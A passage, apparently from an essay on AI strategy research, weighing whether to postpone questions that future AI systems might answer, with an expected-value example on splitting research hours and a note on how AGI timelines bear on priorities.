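Cook and Corlouer admitted that their model dealt poorly with research by other people. In 2026 the prospect of AI systems doing research became a reason to postpone some work. If AI will soon multiply research on AI strategy a hundredfold, human work today on questions that can wait until then may add almost nothing. People who take this view would leave most questions about dividing up space or the laws for superintelligent agents until later, and would work now on early risks, on how AI may weaken checks on power, and on decisions that will be hard to reverse. One rough guess put the hundredfold increase five years away, with a range from 18 months to 15 years.

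Critics agreed that the chance of AI doing the work later should affect priorities, but not that it should rule questions out. If there is a 50% chance that AI will do the work in time and make ours worthless, our work has half the expected value it would otherwise have. That is a modest penalty when some projects are many times as valuable as others. A researcher might have 60 hours to divide between two equally important questions, one urgent and one that AI has a 50% chance of answering in time. If returns are logarithmic, the researcher should spend 40 hours on the urgent question and 20 on the other. If the chance is 90%, the other should still get about five hours. A researcher who spent all 60 hours on the urgent question would have nothing prepared on the other if AI didn't answer it in time.

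They also disagreed about how confident anyone can be that the help will come. The critics found it hard to be more than 90% confident for most questions, because AI might become good at engineering long before philosophy, outsiders might not get access to the best systems, or people might need the answers early enough to persuade others. Supporters of postponing thought that higher confidence was often reasonable. They suggested that someone living before the Industrial Revolution could safely have predicted that people would be much better able to think about space strategy by the time anyone went to the Moon. These supporters still favoured a small amount of early work on postponed questions, in case they were wrong about which ones could wait.

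Preparing for the case in which AI help doesn't arrive might also do more good than the probability of that case suggests, because nobody else would do the work, or less good, if things would then go badly whatever the researcher did. Neither side claimed to know which of these was true.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* makes a similar point about the arrival of AGI. If AGI is far off, building a community of AI safety researchers in China looks more valuable, partly because it takes a long time, which is a reason not to put it off. Detailed plans that use existing techniques are most valuable if AGI is near. Some work is useful in both cases, because researchers who prepare for an early arrival also build a community that can turn to other problems if AGI comes later than they expected.
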